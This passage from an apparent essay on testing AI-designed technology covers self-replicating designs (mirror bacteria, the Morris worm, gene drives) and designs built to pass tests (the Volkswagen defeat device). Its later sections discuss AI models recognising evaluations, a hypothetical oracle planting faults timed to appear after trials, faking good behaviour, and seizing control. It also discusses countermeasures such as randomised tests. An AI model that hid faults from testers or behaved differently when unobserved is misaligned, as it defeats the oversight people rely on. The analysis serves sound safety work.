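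This problem is smaller for most human inventions because understanding tends to grow along with the demonstrations. Engineers who have taken a pump to level 6 usually know which changes in pressure or fuel it will tolerate. For the oracle's catalyst, a level 6 rating means only that it worked under the test conditions. Two technologies with the same rating could therefore differ greatly in how safely people can use them under other conditions.

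Bosch's iron catalysts showed that a design can work without being fully understood, and insisting on a full explanation would have delayed cheap fertiliser. But his group had also seen thousands of mixtures fail, while the oracle's customers might receive only the recipe that worked.

One practical answer is to attach conditions to the rating. The chemists could rate the catalyst level 6 only for purified gas, at one stated pressure, for up to 2,000 hours. If the factory uses dirtier gas or runs for longer, the rating drops until somebody has tested the catalyst under those conditions. They could also rate separately how well anyone can explain how the catalyst works, so that a manager at the gate sees a 6 for demonstration beside a 1 for understanding.

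## Designs that copy themselves

A gram of the oracle's catalyst stays a gram, so a spill can do only limited harm. A self-replicating design doesn't have this limit, because its product makes more copies of itself. A few escaped bacteria, or one copy of a computer worm, can multiply as far as the supply of food or vulnerable machines allows.

Self-copying removes most of the benefit of starting small. In the invented figures for the oracle's chemical process, a failure could do at most 1 unit of damage in the flask and 10,000 in the factory. A product that copies itself could also do 10,000 units of damage from the flask if it escaped. If the flask's barrier fails in one test in 1,000 and an escaped copy always spreads, the expected damage is 10 units per test, ten times the most a flask failure could do without self-copying. Halving the amount in the flask barely changes that figure. Reducing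 it substantially requires a better barrier or a design that can't spread once it is outside.

### The chance that one copy takes hold

Mathematicians model such an escape as a branching process, in which each copy leaves a random number of successors. Let *R* be the average number of successors per copy, the same quantity that epidemiologists estimate for influenza. If *R* is at most 1, the line is certain to die out, except in the artificial case where every copy leaves exactly one successor. If *R* is below 1, the total number of copies that ever exist averages 1/(1 − *R*), which is 10 for an *R* of 0.9 and 100 for an *R* of 0.99.

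If *R* is above 1, the line either dies out early by luck or grows until it runs short of something. Let *q* be the chance that it dies out. This happens only if the lines of all the first copy's successors die out too. If the number of successors follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent chance events, then

*q* = e^(−*R*(1 − *q*)).

The smallest solution is the right one, and 1 − *q* is the chance that the copy takes hold.

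| *R* | One escaped copy takes hold | At least one of ten takes hold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.18 | 0.86 |
| 1.5 | 0.58 | more than 0.999 |
| 2 | 0.80 | more than 0.999 |

Releasing one copy instead of ten greatly lowers the chance that a line takes hold when *R* is barely above 1, but helps much less when *R* is 2. It does not limit the eventual damage if a line does take hold, because at an *R* of 2 that line reaches about a billion copies in 30 generations.

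A single copy is less likely to take hold when spread is uneven. If most copies leave no successors and a few leave many, a copy with an *R* of 1.5 may take hold only about a third of the time. SARS spread unevenly, which may be one reason most of the infected laboratory workers passed it to nobody.

### Why *R* changes outside the laboratory

*R* depends on the surroundings as well as on the design, so testers can't rely on measuring it behind a barrier and releasing only designs that score below 1. A culture flask, for example, has plenty of food and no predators, while a pond has little food and many predators.

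A model of mirror bacteria, the mirror-image microbes described earlier, makes the problem precise. Pla-Mauri, Maull and colleagues, in *Ecological constraints to mirror life* (2026), imagine an invader and a natural resident competing for one scarce nutrient, which returns to the water when cells die. Let *α* be the rate at which a strain takes up the nutrient and *δ* its death rate, with *n* for the natural strain and *m* for the mirror one. The resident multiplies until the free nutrient falls to *δ*ₙ/*α*ₙ, where its births just balance its deaths. A rare invader then reproduces at the rate *α*ₘ*δ*ₙ/*α*ₙ and dies at the rate *δ*ₘ. Dividing the first rate by the second gives

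*R* = (*α*ₘ/*α*ₙ) × (*δ*ₙ/*δ*ₘ).

An invader that feeds half as well as the resident but dies a third as fast has an *R* of 1.5. This *R* depends on the feeding and death rates of both the invader and the resident, so nobody can find it by growing the invader alone.

There are also reasons to distrust small trials in the open. In Pla-Mauri and colleagues' model, a large population of mirror bacteria sometimes survived where a small one died out, because its dead cells supplied mirror nutrients to the living ones. A larger release might therefore survive even if a small one died out. Laboratory tests of a remedy could also mislead. An antibiotic that works fairly well against mirror bacteria in a dish might help them in a real community of microbes by killing the natural competitors that had kept them out.

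### The Morris worm

In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that spreads by itself, on the early internet. According to the appeals court that upheld his conviction in 1991, he wanted to demonstrate weaknesses in computer security and meant the worm to use too little computing time for anyone to notice.

Morris had thought about limiting the worm's growth. Each copy checked whether a new machine already held the worm, and was supposed to leave the machine alone if so. But administrators could have protected their machines by setting them to always return a positive result, so he had the worm copy itself anyway one time in seven. He also expected extra copies to disappear whenever a machine shut down, typically every week or two.

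Robert Morris badly underestimated how often copies of his 1988 worm would check whether a machine was already infected. One time in seven, the worm installed another copy even if the machine was. Suppose a machine shuts down every ten days, which clears any copies. If it is checked once in that time, it gains a seventh of an extra copy on average. If it is checked 100 times a day, it gains about 14 extra copies by the first evening, and each of those starts checking machines too. Computers at universities, military sites and medical research centres slowed down or crashed. The usual estimate is that the worm infected 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the internet, but that was largely a guess.

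Morris and a friend at Harvard sent out instructions for killing the worm, but the worm had clogged the network and the message arrived too late to help. CrowdStrike's corrected file also came too late for many machines.

A sealed test would probably have caught this mistake. The number of questions each machine receives depends mainly on how busy the copies are and how many there are per machine, not on the size of the network, so ten isolated computers left running for a day should have filled up in much the same way. Small, sealed tests of self-replicating designs can still reveal faults like Morris's, which appear without an outside ecosystem.

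### The warning about mirror bacteria

Natural proteins are made of "left-handed" amino acids and natural DNA is made of "right-handed" building blocks. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* (2025) records two public American grants in 2019, totalling nearly $4 million, for work towards designing and safely deploying mirror cells.

In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) that nobody should make mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules in natural bacteria. Some of them had long hoped to make such bacteria, and most had at first doubted the danger. The paper summarises a much longer technical report. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules. In experiments, mirror proteins resist the cutting that normally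 prepares proteins for immune recognition, and they don't reliably trigger antibodies. Bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin and gut, and a healthy body clears them. It might fail to clear mirror bacteria, which could then multiply in people, animals and plants.

Outside a host, the viruses that kill natural bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many predators might be unable to digest them. Some nutrients have no handedness, and Adamala and colleagues think many environments contain enough of these for common bacteria to grow. They say their analysis is uncertain, but they "cannot rule out" lethal infections across a large share of plant and animal species.

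They considered safeguards and rejected them. Even high-containment laboratories have accidents, as past escapes show. Organisms can evolve to overcome a built-in weakness. Even a perfectly contained strain would show that such an organism can be made, and other people could then remove its safeguards or make a version without any. Treatments and resistant crops might protect some places, but nobody could deploy them across the whole living world.

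John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute told Scientific American, in *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, that none of the group had found a countermeasure good enough "to save the biosphere". His institute writes in *Risks of mirror bacteria* that it can think of no containment strategy that would offset the risks. The technical report, which Hanks quotes in The Debrief, predicts that releasing mirror viruses to attack the bacteria would lower their peak population but not prevent irreversible harm. A biologist who once worked on mirror cells recalls in *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that she and her colleagues could not imagine "a definite way to safeguard mirror life".

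### Natural barriers and narrower limits

Other scientists doubt that mirror bacteria would spread at all. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist, told Scientific American that they would be at a "gross competitive disadvantage". The 2026 model partly supports him. When it includes several nutrients, a mirror strain that dies as fast as its natural counterpart always fails to spread when rare, because natural life fills the environment with food of the wrong handedness for the mirror strain.

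The conclusion changes if mirror cells die more slowly than the resident cells. Suppose, for illustration, that mirror cells use natural-handed food half as well as natural cells do, and that a tenth of recycled material has no handedness. Mirror cells can then invade if their death rate is below 55% of the resident's, which would happen if predators and viruses caused more than 45% of the resident's deaths and spared the mirror cells entirely. If mirror cells couldn't use natural-handed food at all, that share would have to exceed 90%. Nobody knows the real values, so the model can show which measurements matter but can't predict whether an invasion would succeed. An invader needs an *R* above 1 in only one habitat to establish itself there, so showing that most habitats would exclude it doesn't rule out an invasion.

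In a 2026 report on synthetic cells, the National Academies say that mirror cells would probably face strong constraints outside the laboratory, and that the danger depends more on what an organism can do than on its handedness alone. They see uncertainty as the main issue and recommend "cautious, staged research". But the report also notes that finding out whether natural enemies could harm mirror organisms would take experiments with a fully working mirror system. Those experiments might themselves be the dangerous step, so safe staging can only cover computer models and tests of separate mirror molecules, which don't reproduce. Adamala and colleagues support such research.

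The second work, the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), summarises a September 2025 workshop. It records individual speakers' opinions, not a consensus. Several speakers said there was little good evidence about the threat, and one thought natural barriers might prevent researchers from ever making a self-replicating mirror organism. James Smith, whose organisation had requested the workshop, wanted clear technical milestones at which everybody would stop and weigh the evidence. The last milestone would come before anyone could make such an organism.

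Most of the remaining dispute is about where to put those gates. Glass told Nature that "pretty much everybody agrees" mirror life would be a bad thing, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Weigh the Risks of 'Mirror Life'* (2025). Kate Adamala wants a worldwide treaty against it but doubts one will pass. Ting Zhu, who studies mirror-image molecules, prefers more discussion and complains that the debate shifted abruptly to calls for hard limits on basic research and its funding (Zhu, 2025). The Congressional Research Service reports that some researchers consider a moratorium premature because nobody has shown that mirror life is feasible or dangerous.

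A RAND scientist writing in Issues in Science and Technology wants the limit on such research set at an early stage. He argues that someone bent on mass harm could not do all the foundational research alone, but might manage the last few steps if legitimate laboratories had done the rest. He accepts that this limit could prevent some useful science. His argument is persuasive if the worst case is real, which the doubters dispute.

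### Limits built into the design

Biologists can also put a barrier inside the organism, most commonly by making it depend on a nutrient that only the laboratory supplies. In 2015 Farren Isaacs and colleagues at Yale reported a strain of *E. coli* that needed a synthetic amino acid not found in nature. They tested about 100 billion cells, for seven days on plates or 20 days in liquid, and found none that could live without it. Under American guidance, one escape per 100 million cells is acceptable.

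This result is impressive, but even a very low escape rate could leave many survivors in a large culture. By the rule of three, finding no escapes among 100 billion cells is compatible with a rate of up to three in 100 billion. A litre of dense culture holds about a trillion cells, so up to 30 might be able to live without the nutrient. A 10,000-litre tank might hold up to 300,000. The true numbers could be zero, and laboratory *E. coli* usually competes poorly in the wild, so the protection is probably ample for ordinary strains. But if a design had an *R* of 2 outside, a single escaped cell that could live without the nutrient would take hold about four times in five. Isaacs also signed the 2024 warning.

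Adding a second dependence helps if the two fail independently. If one cell in a million escapes each, one in a trillion should escape both. That calculation accounts for chance mutations, but not for a technician who uses the wrong strain or a person who deliberately removes both safeguards. The National Academies want the US government to fund studies of how well genetic limits on growth work outside the laboratory, where data are still scarce.

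The safest test version can't replicate at all. Its *R* is zero, so the amount that testers make still limits the harm it can do. Four of the eight synthetic cells in the National Academies' report can't replicate, including the household mould detector. Testers can use such cells to learn whether a sensor works or a product is toxic, but not how a replicating version would spread or evolve. They must also check that the cells really can't replicate. Viruses disabled for medical use can occasionally regain the ability to replicate by picking up genes from the cells in which they grow, so manufacturers test for this.

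A compromise is to let a design copy itself for only a few generations. With an *R* of 2 and a limit of ten generations, one copy leads to about 2,000 in total. If each act of copying has a one-in-a-million chance of disabling the limit, the chance of this happening at least once is about 0.2%. A limit of 30 generations would allow about two billion copies, some 2,000 of them without a working limit. The calculation also depends on knowing *R* outside. If it were 5 instead of 2, even the ten-generation limit would allow 12 million copies, about a dozen of them without a working limit.

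### Gene-drive mosquitoes, from cage to field

Malaria researchers have tried to work through these problems in phases. A gene drive is a genetic element that gets itself inherited by more than half of an animal's offspring, so it can spread even if it harms its carriers. In a stable population, each mosquito leaves two surviving offspring on average. If a share *d* of them inherit the drive, and carriers leave *w* times as many offspring as other mosquitoes, then while carriers are rare

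*R* = 2*dw*.

An ordinary gene has a *d* of one half, so its *R* equals *w*, and it becomes rarer if it harms its carriers at all. A drive that is passed to 95% of offspring and reduces its carriers' fertility by a fifth has an *R* of about 1.5.

The World Health Organization's guidance recommends testing modified mosquitoes in laboratory cages, then in confined field trials, then in staged open releases, with monitoring afterwards. Cage tests have revealed faults. An early gene drive from a group at Imperial College London spread at first but declined over 25 generations, because mosquitoes with mutations that blocked it had an advantage. The group then targeted a gene that tolerates very few changes. It reported in 2018 that this drive had wiped out small caged populations within 7 to 11 generations, and in 2021 that it had done the same within a year in large cages that allowed more natural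 behaviour. The large cages were in Italy, outside the African mosquito species' natural range, which provided a second safeguard if any escaped.

Target Malaria, a research consortium that includes the Imperial group, planned to approach the field through mosquitoes without a drive.

| Step | *R* if the mosquitoes get out | What testers can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Gene drive in cages | Probably above 1 | Whether the drive spreads and whether resistance appears |
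| Sterile males in a village | 0 | How released males survive and move |
| Males that father mostly sons, without a drive | Below 1 if carriers are weaker | How a fertile modified strain performs outdoors |
| Gene drive in the field | Above 1 if it works | How the drive spreads in the wild |

In July 2019 the consortium released several thousand male mosquitoes in Bana, a village in Burkina Faso. Some were genetically modified and sterile, and the others were unmodified for comparison. The modified males survived less well and travelled less far than the unmodified ones, which a cage trial might not have shown. The possible harm was tightly limited, because sterile males leave no descendants and male mosquitoes don't bite.

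In August 2025, with government approval, the Target Malaria consortium went to another village, Souroukoudingan, and released fertile male mosquitoes that father mostly sons. Campaigners had opposed its work for years. Within days the authorities suspended the project and sealed its facilities. On 22 August the research ministry ended all the consortium's activities in the country and ordered the remaining modified mosquitoes destroyed. Target Malaria said it had followed national law throughout. It could not complete the fertile-male stage there, and it had never released a gene drive.

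The government could stop this experiment because the modified genes should fade from the wild population without further releases, but closing a laboratory would not have stopped a working gene drive. Moving from fertile males to a drive raises *R* from below 1 to above it, and releasing fewer mosquitoes does not make that change gradual. At an *R* of 1.5, ten carriers would almost certainly be enough to start the spread. Some researchers have therefore proposed a first release on a remote island, or drives built to run out after a limited number of generations. An island release would stay contained only if nobody carried mosquitoes off by boat, and a drive that runs out would leave testers unsure how a lasting one behaves. Burkina Faso has six neighbours, so several governments would need to agree at the last gate, before the first release of a lasting drive on the mainland.

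## Designs made to pass their tests

Nobody hid the faults in T2's reactor or CrowdStrike's update, but a designer who wants a product to pass its tests and fail afterwards will make it fail only under conditions that the tests leave out.

The simplest trigger for a hidden fault is a later date, since a program can check the calendar. The fault may also depend on how many units are in use. If a designer programmed household heaters to switch on at the same second, nobody would notice in a trial of 1,000 heaters, but ten million of them, at 2 kilowatts each, would suddenly draw 20 gigawatts and could black out a country. Signs of real use could also trigger the fault. A program that controls a reactor could behave perfectly until its readings contain the small irregularities of real instruments, which a simulator may lack.

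There are fewer ways to hide sabotage in a simple material than in software. A saboteur can't program a catalyst to fail on a certain date and would have to rely on chemistry, perhaps by choosing a material that crumbles after 3,000 hours when the pilot plant will run for only 2,000.

### Why repeating the trials stops helping

Suppose the oracle has also written the reactor's control program. Before testing it, the chemists think there is a 70% chance that the program is sound, a 20% chance that it has an accidental fault that makes it fail in one trial in 100, and a 10% chance that it has a hidden fault that never shows in their usual kind of trial.

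A program with the honest fault would pass all *n* trials with probability 0.99ⁿ, so after *n* clean trials the chemists multiply its 20% by 0.99ⁿ. They leave the other two figures unchanged, because a sound program and a sabotaged one would both have passed every trial. They then divide each figure by the new total to get the updated chances.

| Clean trials | Sound | Honest fault | Hidden fault |
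|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| 100 | 80.2% | 8.4% | 11.5% |
| 500 | 87.4% | 0.2% | 12.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 87.5% | 0% | 12.5% |

The first 500 trials are well worth running, but the next 999,500 add only about a tenth of a percentage point to confidence in the design. The chance of a hidden fault rises, because passing the trials rules out only the kind of fault that would show up in them. After a million trials without a failure, the rule of three would put the failure rate below three in a million, but only under conditions like those in the trials.

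Now suppose the chemists run a single trial of a new kind, with a 50% chance of setting off the hidden fault if there is one. If the program passes, the chance of a hidden fault falls from 12.5% to about 6.7%, a drop that a million trials of the old kind could not produce.

### The Volkswagen diesels

For years, Volkswagen sold cars designed to pass their emissions tests. To sell a new model in the United States, a manufacturer needed a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). According to the facts Volkswagen accepted in its plea agreement with the Justice Department, each application had to include emissions results from a published test procedure. During the test, the car follows a fixed pattern of speeds on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets it drive in place.

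EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* describes car software that detected emissions tests and turned the emissions controls fully on only during them. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful pollutants. The affected models go back to 2009.

The study that exposed the difference was meant to measure emissions from American diesel cars on real roads. European researchers had already found diesel cars exceeding their emissions limits on the road by an average of four to seven times. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, paid West Virginia University to test some in the United States. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team drove three cars with portable instruments over five Californian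 routes, including motorways, city streets and a mountain road. California's regulator also had two of the cars tested in its laboratory. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later identified those two as Volkswagens.

| Car | Nitrogen oxides in the laboratory | Nitrogen oxides on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen that traps nitrogen oxides | About half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
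| Volkswagen that treats the exhaust with urea | Just over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| Another maker's car that uses urea | No laboratory test | At or below the limit, but about 10 times the limit on the mountain road |

The road tests should have been easier to pass in one respect, because the engines were already warm and emissions are usually highest after a cold start. The team also drove the second Volkswagen nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State. Its emissions averaged about six times the limit, but it met the limit on flat stretches of motorway with cruise control set to about 120 kilometres an hour, so it would have passed a road test done only there.

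Thompson and colleagues tested three cars, far too few to show how common such a fault is, and confined their conclusions to those cars. But a single car can show that a fault exists, and cars with the same software are effectively copies of one design. More laboratory tests would not have helped. The American rules also called for tests on cars that had covered at least 50,000 miles, but those were done on a dynamometer too. The Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* puts the number of cars sold in the United States at about 590,000, and officials could presumably have tested every one on a dynamometer and seen nearly all of them pass.

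The road tests did not reveal the cause. A bad reading like the third car's on the mountain road does not prove cheating, since emissions controls may work poorly on steep hills. Regulators had to press Volkswagen for an explanation. According to the Los Angeles Times (2017), the company at first denied using a device to defeat the test and admitted it only in September 2015, about 16 months after the study. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that three generations of the company's cars had a second set of engine settings, intended to run only during certification tests.

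The road study was also cheap, while Volkswagen's criminal penalty alone was $2.8 billion. In slides about the project, the university's engine research centre, CAFEE (2019), puts the award at about $69,387, little more than a third of what the team first proposed, and says "serendipity" played a major role.

### What an unexpected test can miss

The road test exposed the cheating because Volkswagen's engineers had not planned for it. Their software cut emissions only when it recognised a test, so any test it didn't recognise was likely to reveal the cars' true emissions.

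A more careful saboteur would instead make the product behave well unless it detects a definite sign that the tests are over. If Volkswagen's cars had run their full emissions controls everywhere until a certain date in 2016, the West Virginia team would have found three fairly clean cars. An unexpected test is therefore much better evidence against a fault that is absent only during known tests than against one that appears only after a particular signal.

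### AI models that recognise tests

AI models sometimes recognise that they are being evaluated. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the rate of such recognition rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental OpenAI training run. These figures apply only to that run. Researchers mostly detect recognition by reading a model's written reasoning, so they would miss a model that recognised a test without writing that it had. Models also mistake real systems for simulated ones, as some apparently did in the breaches of 2026.

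Good test results are harder to interpret when a design was made to pass the test. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* points out that if developers change how they train a model and then see fewer cases of deception, the model may have become more honest, better at deceiving, or better at judging when it would get caught. The paper compares the problem to that of Lance Armstrong, the cyclist who seemed unusually clean while rivals failed drug tests, but who turned out to have run a sophisticated doping operation.

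If a model recognised 20.6% of tests and misbehaved in all the others, nearly four tests in five could expose it. But a model that misbehaved only when confident that a task was real might pass almost all of them. To assess that danger, researchers would need to know how often a model is rightly confident that nobody is testing it, which the 20.6% figure does not measure.

These findings concern models that notice when they are being tested. They do not show that any model has designed a reactor, drug or program with a fault timed to appear after its trials. To do that, a model would need a motive, a good knowledge of the product's tests and the skill to build the fault.

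The findings do weaken one argument for trusting the oracle, its record. If the oracle can tell a practice order from a real one, it could supply 40 good designs for practice and a bad one when the company means to build it. The chemists can make this harder by asking only for designs they might really use, then drawing lots after delivery to decide which to build and which to take apart for inspection.

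### The fusion generator in the garage

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* that people usually make technology work by trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. This method fails if they can't see what went wrong, or if a new system has to work the first time because a failure would leave nobody able to fix it.

Problems can become hidden without anyone intending to hide them. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the error messages on a dashboard. The developers fix some errors and stop the program from reporting others, so the dashboard improves while customers have as much trouble as before. He thinks that training AI on human approval similarly removes the faults people notice and leaves those they overlook. An oracle trained on test scores could likewise keep the faults its tests miss.

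Wentworth's best-known example involves a design with no fault. Someone asks an AI model for a cheap fusion generator that people can build in a garage. The generator works as promised, and the inventor publishes the plans. Nobody had thought to ask whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb, and nothing prompted the model to say that it could. The generator would have passed every test. Wentworth first told the story in *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, where he stresses that publishing the plans is irreversible.

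Several readers disagreed with Wentworth on this. One called it a story about misuse, which calls for controls on who gets a powerful model and what they can do with it. Another said that no tool is safe for everyone, and that accident rates have fallen for centuries as people learned to handle dangerous tools more carefully. Wentworth replied that safety shouldn't depend on every user asking the right question. If each of 1,000 users has a 1% chance of forgetting to ask, at least one will almost certainly forget, whereas a designer who builds in the safeguard runs that 1% risk only once. The second reader thought users' error rate might keep falling fast enough to limit total accidents. That seems optimistic for a design that could turn into a bomb, since a single mistake could be disastrous.

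Testers might have caught this danger if they had first calculated the most energy the materials could release. A gram of deuterium and tritium, the usual fusion fuel, can release about as much energy as 80 tons of TNT, which would surely have made them think of bombs. But that calculation only works for harms that depend on energy, so it would have missed leaded petrol, another of Wentworth's examples, which made engines run better while slowly harming people's brains. Measuring that harm in a test would have taken decades and a large population, although people already knew that lead was poisonous and had reason to look.

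Wentworth also doubts that asking the AI what to look for would help. He imagines a medieval lord who has never heard of gunpowder and watches a rival's technologist mix the ingredients. One AI adviser warns that the powder will explode, and another claims that the mixing is a ceremony that lets people see distant places. The lord doesn't know enough to judge between them, and to check, he would have to make explosives from a stranger's recipe.

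Testing small quantities would help the lord more than Wentworth acknowledges. With a pinch of powder and a long fuse, he could safely learn that the mixture burns fiercely. But gunpowder needs confinement to explode, and a loose pinch only flares, so he might conclude that the mixture was just useful for lighting fires. T2's recipe likewise seemed much milder in open cells than in sealed ones. The lord would probably survive a small test, but he would still need some idea of which conditions to try.

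### Dangers that nobody can safely test

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, asks how people could know that an advanced AI system would refuse an opportunity to seize control. They can watch it in safe situations, but the only direct test is to give it a real opportunity. If it takes the opportunity, they may be unable to try again. He calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes". *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* makes the same point with King Lear, whose elder daughters flattered him until he handed over his kingdom.

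Few designs are this dangerous. If the oracle's factory explodes, people may die, but the survivors can investigate and build a safer one. Carlsmith's problem applies most clearly to products that copy themselves, such as a lasting gene drive or a mirror bacterium, because the first real test outdoors could be irreversible.

He doesn't conclude that the problem is hopeless. People trust close friends not to kill them without ever having tested it, and the Moon landing succeeded on the first attempt that mattered. The only dangerous situations a system has to handle safely are the ones it will actually meet. Researchers can also run far more safe tests on an AI model than anyone could run on a person, and study how its behaviour changes from one kind of safe situation to another.

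The chemists could check each stage of their reactor's testing against a forecast, as flight testers do. A good match is useful evidence if the AI that designed the reactor is honest. But a hostile AI could design it to match the forecast at the pilot stage and depart from it only in the factory. This is why Carlsmith puts so much weight on first making sure that a system isn't faking good behaviour.

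### How well the replies hold up

People more hopeful about oracles reply that nobody has to accept whatever an oracle proposes. The simplest rule is to reject any design that people can't understand. This should work well for familiar products, such as a pump made from standard parts, but it would have ruled out Bosch's iron catalysts. A company with less cautious rivals will also be under pressure to relax the rule.

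People must also examine the design itself rather than rely on the designer's explanation of it. American regulators required carmakers to describe and justify every device that could change how the emissions controls worked, and refused to certify any car with a device meant to defeat the test, but Volkswagen still got certificates for cars that had one. An oracle asked to explain its catalyst could likewise describe everything accurately except the fault.

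Asking for simple designs makes that inspection easier, and sometimes makes complete testing possible. A controller with ten on-off inputs, no memory and no clock can face only 1,024 combinations, so testers can try them all and find any hidden trigger. With 60 inputs there are about a billion billion combinations, and testing them all at a million trials a second would take more than 36,000 years. If even the small controller had a clock, it could pass every test and still be designed to misbehave at a later date.

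A simple design can still contain one bad choice. Suppose two alloys would both suit the reactor, but only the oracle knows that one cracks after a few years in the factory's dirtier gas. It could recommend that alloy for true reasons, such as price and ease of welding. The chemists could instead list the acceptable alloys themselves and pick one at random. This takes the decision away from the oracle and, if both alloys are otherwise acceptable, halves the chance of getting the bad one. Similarly, they can prescribe how a program's code must be laid out, which leaves the oracle fewer choices in which to hide anything.

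Independent designs are more useful against sabotage than against honest error in one respect. Two teams may make the same mistake because the problem is hard, but two saboteurs who can't communicate would only match by happening to pick the same trigger and the same wrong action. A company could therefore run two independently designed control programs side by side in the factory and shut the reactor down whenever they disagree. This can catch a fault when it appears, even if no earlier test could have found it. But it only works for designs whose outputs can be compared continuously, which rules out most catalysts and drugs. The designers must also be independent, and two copies of one model, or two models with similar training, might choose the same trigger without communicating.

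The Volkswagen case supports varying the tests more than any other response. Suppose a fault might hide in any of 200 conditions, and testers can try only 20. If they always use a published list of 20, a saboteur who reads it can always hide the fault in one of the other 180. If they instead draw 20 at random after receiving the design, they have a 10% chance of finding the fault, whichever condition the saboteur picked. Repeating the draw for each of ten batches raises that chance to about 65%, though customers will be using the earlier batches in the meantime.

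This works only if the right condition is among the 200 and the testers can reproduce it. They can set a program's clock forward by ten years or simulate ten million heaters on a computer. It is harder to imitate real use in every detail, and they can't safely release a lasting gene drive as a test. Designers can also prepare for a test once they know about it, such as a fixed road test that regulators add to the rules, so testers have to keep choosing some of the conditions after the design is finished.
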